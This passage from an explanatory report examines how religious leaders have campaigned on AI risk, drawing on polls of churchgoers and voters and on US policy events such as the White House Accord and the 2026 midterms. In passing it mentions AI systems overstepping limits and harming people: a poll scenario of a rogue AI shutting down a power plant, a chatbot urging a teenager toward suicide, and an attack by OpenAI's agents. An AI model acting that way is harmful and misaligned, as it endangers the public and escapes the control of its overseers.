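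This reply is convincing for harms that come from careless training or rushed releases, but some harms have other causes. A data centre uses as much electricity for a well-aligned model as for a dangerous one. Police can abuse facial recognition using an old, small system that limits on the most advanced models wouldn't affect. And a worker can lose her job to an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. These harms need their own laws, whatever governments decide about superintelligence.

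Religious leaders have sometimes addressed both immediate harms and catastrophic risk with one request. The clergy who asked Congress in November 2025 not to override state AI laws wrote about children and workers, but they were also defending California's law on catastrophic risk.

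## Whether believers share the concern and whether policy has moved

Religious leaders who sign letters about AI don't necessarily speak for their congregations. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that most American believers are uneasy about AI, but so are most other Americans. There is much less evidence that faith coalitions have changed government policy, and the best of it concerns policies on children rather than catastrophic risk.

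### Worry about AI in church

Pollsters mostly ask churchgoers about church. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61% of American Protestant churchgoers agreed in September 2025 with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity". The online survey covered 1,200 people who attend services at least once a month. Agreement was higher among those with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%).

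The statement doesn't specify what kind of influence people fear. One person may have been thinking of chatbots that teach false doctrine, and another of neighbours who consult a machine instead of coming to church. Lifeway asked nothing about catastrophe. Churchgoers split almost evenly on its other questions, which were about sermons. Some 44% saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare one, and 42% would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI. About half of those under 50 wanted such a sermon, but only a third of those aged 65 or over did. A safety group that sends pastors sermon starters on AI can expect a mixed reception.

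Pastors also worried mainly about practical matters. Lifeway telephoned 1,003 of them the same month. Their concerns included errors (84%) and bias (76%), according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. One in ten used AI regularly and about a third were experimenting with it, The Baptist Paper reported. Lifeway Research belongs to the Southern Baptist publishing house that organised the Brentwood Statement, and the statement's drafters worked in conjunction with the research, which helps explain why the questions were about ministry.

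Barna, a Christian research firm, found stronger worries among practising Christians. Some 73% were concerned that AI would cause people to lose their faith, 72% that it would replace pastors, and 65% that it would begin to replace God. Judging by the last figure, many ordinary believers share the Vatican's fear of idolatry. Yet 34% of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all adults.

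Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Its partner was Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and announced the results in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI*, based on research with Pushpay, another supplier of church software, found that only 5% of churches have AI guidelines. Companies that sell to churches have a commercial reason to ask how churches use technology and little reason to ask about extinction, though these partnerships don't make the figures wrong.

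### Whether religious people differ from everyone else

The most useful comparison comes from a university poll with no connection to a church or an AI campaign. Marquette Law School (2026) asked 982 American adults between 8 and 16 April 2026 whether the development of AI was good or bad for society, and 70 percent said it was bad. The percentages by religion in the table come from the poll's detailed results.

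| Group | Called AI "a bad thing" | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Attend services more than once a week | 64% | 76 |
| Once a week | 67% | 183 |
| Once or twice a month | 68% | 67 |
| A few times a year | 69% | 136 |
| Seldom | 73% | 236 |
| Never | 73% | 264 |
| Born-again Protestants | 74% | 250 |
| Mainline Protestants | 70% | 177 |
| Roman Catholics | 65% | 170 |
| Other religions | 65% | 94 |
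| No religion | 71% | 272 |

Frequent churchgoers were slightly less negative about AI than people who never attend, but the groups are small. The most observant group had only 76 people, so its figure could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. When the groups are combined into larger ones, about 66% of people who attend at least weekly called AI bad, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never attend. Chance alone could produce a gap of roughly that size. Born-again Protestants and people with no religion gave nearly the same answers.

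Churchgoers also differ from other Americans in ways other than belief. In the Marquette poll, Republicans were less negative about AI than Democrats (65% against 73%), and people with a bachelor's degree were less negative than those with only a high school education (64% against 75%). If, for illustration, 60% of weekly churchgoers were Republicans but only 35% of people who never attend, the eight-point difference between the parties would account for about two points of the gap between the two groups. Women attend church more often than men and are more negative about AI, which would make churchgoers as a group more negative.

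It is unknown whether faith makes Americans more or less worried about AI, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of religious and non-religious people of the same age, party and education. Marquette's tables break down results by one characteristic at a time.

Marquette found a clearer difference over data centres. Roughly 62% of weekly churchgoers thought the costs outweighed the benefits, compared with 76% of people who never attend. Party may explain much of this difference too, since the figures were also 62% for Republicans and 76% for Democrats.

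Question wording affects these totals considerably. Marquette's respondents had to choose between good and bad, whereas Pew Research Center (2026) let people say they were equally concerned and excited. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026, 37% chose that answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited.

A year earlier, Pew had put the share who were more concerned at 50%. Since then, religious leaders had signed most of the joint calls for limits on AI and Leo had published his encyclical, yet the figure rose by only two points. The encyclical might still have changed Catholic opinion without moving the national total. Marquette's poll can't show whether it did, because the interviews took place a month before Leo released it, but the poll's figure for Catholics would be a useful baseline for a later survey.

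### The pope's words without the pope's name

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 voters, with a national sample and extra interviews in six mostly Republican states. The institute showed voters five statements about AI from public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", much the same request that Marc Andreessen had mocked online. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's own statement that developing AI is a moral obligation.

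The result shows that Leo's message appeals to people who don't know it is his, but not that they would follow him. His statement was also the easiest of the five to accept, since few people oppose moral discernment. Senator Josh Hawley's harsher claim that AI works against "the working man" won 44%. The institute campaigns against federal preemption and has a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so it had an interest in finding voters sceptical of the industry. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured AI companies.

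### Fear of catastrophe among voters

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but few treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

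A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly. About 2% expected extinction and did rank it that highly, or roughly one in fourteen of all those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. Some may have doubted that politicians could do anything about it. Others may have given a quick answer to an unfamiliar question, as people probably also did when FLI asked about extinction in October 2025.

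Toscano and Stone asked voters about smaller disasters. Sixty-nine percent wanted heavy penalties for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Seventy percent wanted them for a company whose system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 70% for one whose chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Voters can evidently worry about both children and loss of control.

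These results cover voters in general. Theologians disagree about whether God would let humanity die out, but there seems to be no comparable survey of religious people's views on extinction.

### What would show that a coalition changed a decision

If a letter's signers get the result they wanted, that is weak evidence that the letter had influence, because many other people usually wanted the same result. A legislator's statement that clergy had changed her mind would be better evidence, especially if she had previously taken the opposite position. But politicians like to flatter religious voters, so her earlier votes would be worth checking. A clause that repeats a letter's wording would be stronger evidence, if the letter came first and the two texts had not both borrowed from a safety group. A vote that followed lobbying is evidence of influence only if there is reason to think it would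 otherwise have gone differently.

A law is stronger evidence of a religious coalition's influence when few other groups asked for it. Parents, unions and state attorneys general all want rules about chatbots and children. Far fewer people asked Congress to require human approval of every military strike that an AI recommends, so a law requiring that would be stronger evidence.

The strongest evidence so far that religious groups have influenced AI policy is Hawley's bill on AI companions. Chow reported that a policy working group from the Faith Family Technology Network "shaped the final text". This is nearly as good as evidence that the bill borrowed a clause from the group, but Chow did not identify the words that changed, and comparing drafts would settle how much the group contributed. Influencing a bill is also less significant than influencing a law. Hawley already had strong views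 on chatbots and children, the subject of the bill, and parents were campaigning on it too.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress who are guided by their faith, especially on the right. His account is plausible and he has watched this influence closely, but his organisation publicises the faith leaders' letters and benefits if people think they work. A statement from one of those members of Congress would be more convincing.

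### State bills in 2026

In 2025, faith leaders helped defend the states' freedom to pass AI laws, but their influence on particular state AI bills in 2026 remains unproven. State legislators had plenty of other reasons to act, and public opinion alone might have been enough. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children.

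Delaware may provide a clearer test, because the faith leaders who opposed legal personhood for AI in December made an unusual argument about what a person is. If lawmakers there reject AI-run companies and cite that argument, the signers can reasonably claim some of the credit. If the lawmakers cite only unpaid debts and who can be sued, ordinary business concerns would be enough to explain the decision.

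### The UN speech and the White House Accord

The main evidence that religious leaders have not influenced policy is President Trump's own position on AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in", Gina Christian reported. He also wanted to rename all artificial intelligence "superintelligence". Evangelical leaders had asked him 16 months earlier to guard against machines that nobody can control, and Pope Leo had since asked for slower development. Trump also disregarded calls for a slowdown from executives including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

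Trump nevertheless accepted some restraint a week later. On 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of commitments that again uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures do not by themselves slow AI development.

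Religious leaders had asked for something like these auditors when Kim, Johnnie Moore and the other signers of the 2025 Joint Statement in Rome called for independent evaluation of AI systems. But Amodei, whose company is one of the six, had proposed outside evaluators that same September. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July had also given the government and the companies an obvious reason to want more scrutiny. The accord therefore fails the test of granting a request distinctive to religious leaders. They would need evidence from the negotiations to claim a part in it.

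### The midterm campaigns

White evangelicals make up about a quarter of American voters. In December 2025, Chow suggested that their criticism of AI could widen the split between Trump's technology allies and his supporters before the midterm elections. Brad Littlejohn, who runs the Faith Family Technology Network with Toscano, told Chow that a growing number of conservative Christians were realising they disagreed with the administration about AI.

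Toscano and Stone tried to measure how much support a candidate might lose over such disagreement. They told each voter about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether it made the voter more or less likely to support that candidate. Trump voters in the most Republican states were less likely to support Republicans who backed federal preemption, whereas those in Democratic states were more likely to. Voters of both parties favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children.

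People in such an experiment know almost nothing else about the candidate, so AI affects their choice more than it would in a real election. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking what voters say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, while 46% named the cost of living.

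Churches were also badly placed to turn concern about AI into votes. In April, 79% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that churches should not support one candidate over another. A pastor can preach about AI without naming a candidate, but any effect on the election result is then even harder to trace.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If that is right, religious opposition to AI can't have decided many votes either.

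The candidates' themes match what voters had been telling pollsters all year. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry about job losses is rising. Marquette Law School found that the share of adults who think data centres cost more than they are worth rose from 62% in January to 69% in April, with increases among supporters of both parties. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that nearly eight in ten voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Religious leaders share several of these concerns and may have strengthened them, but candidates could have learned of all of them from polls.

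With the change of control in Congress, the conservative Republicans whom MacKenzie considered most open to clergy will no longer decide which bills reach a vote. But a strong AI law would still need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, and Democrats can't reach two-thirds without many of those Republicans.
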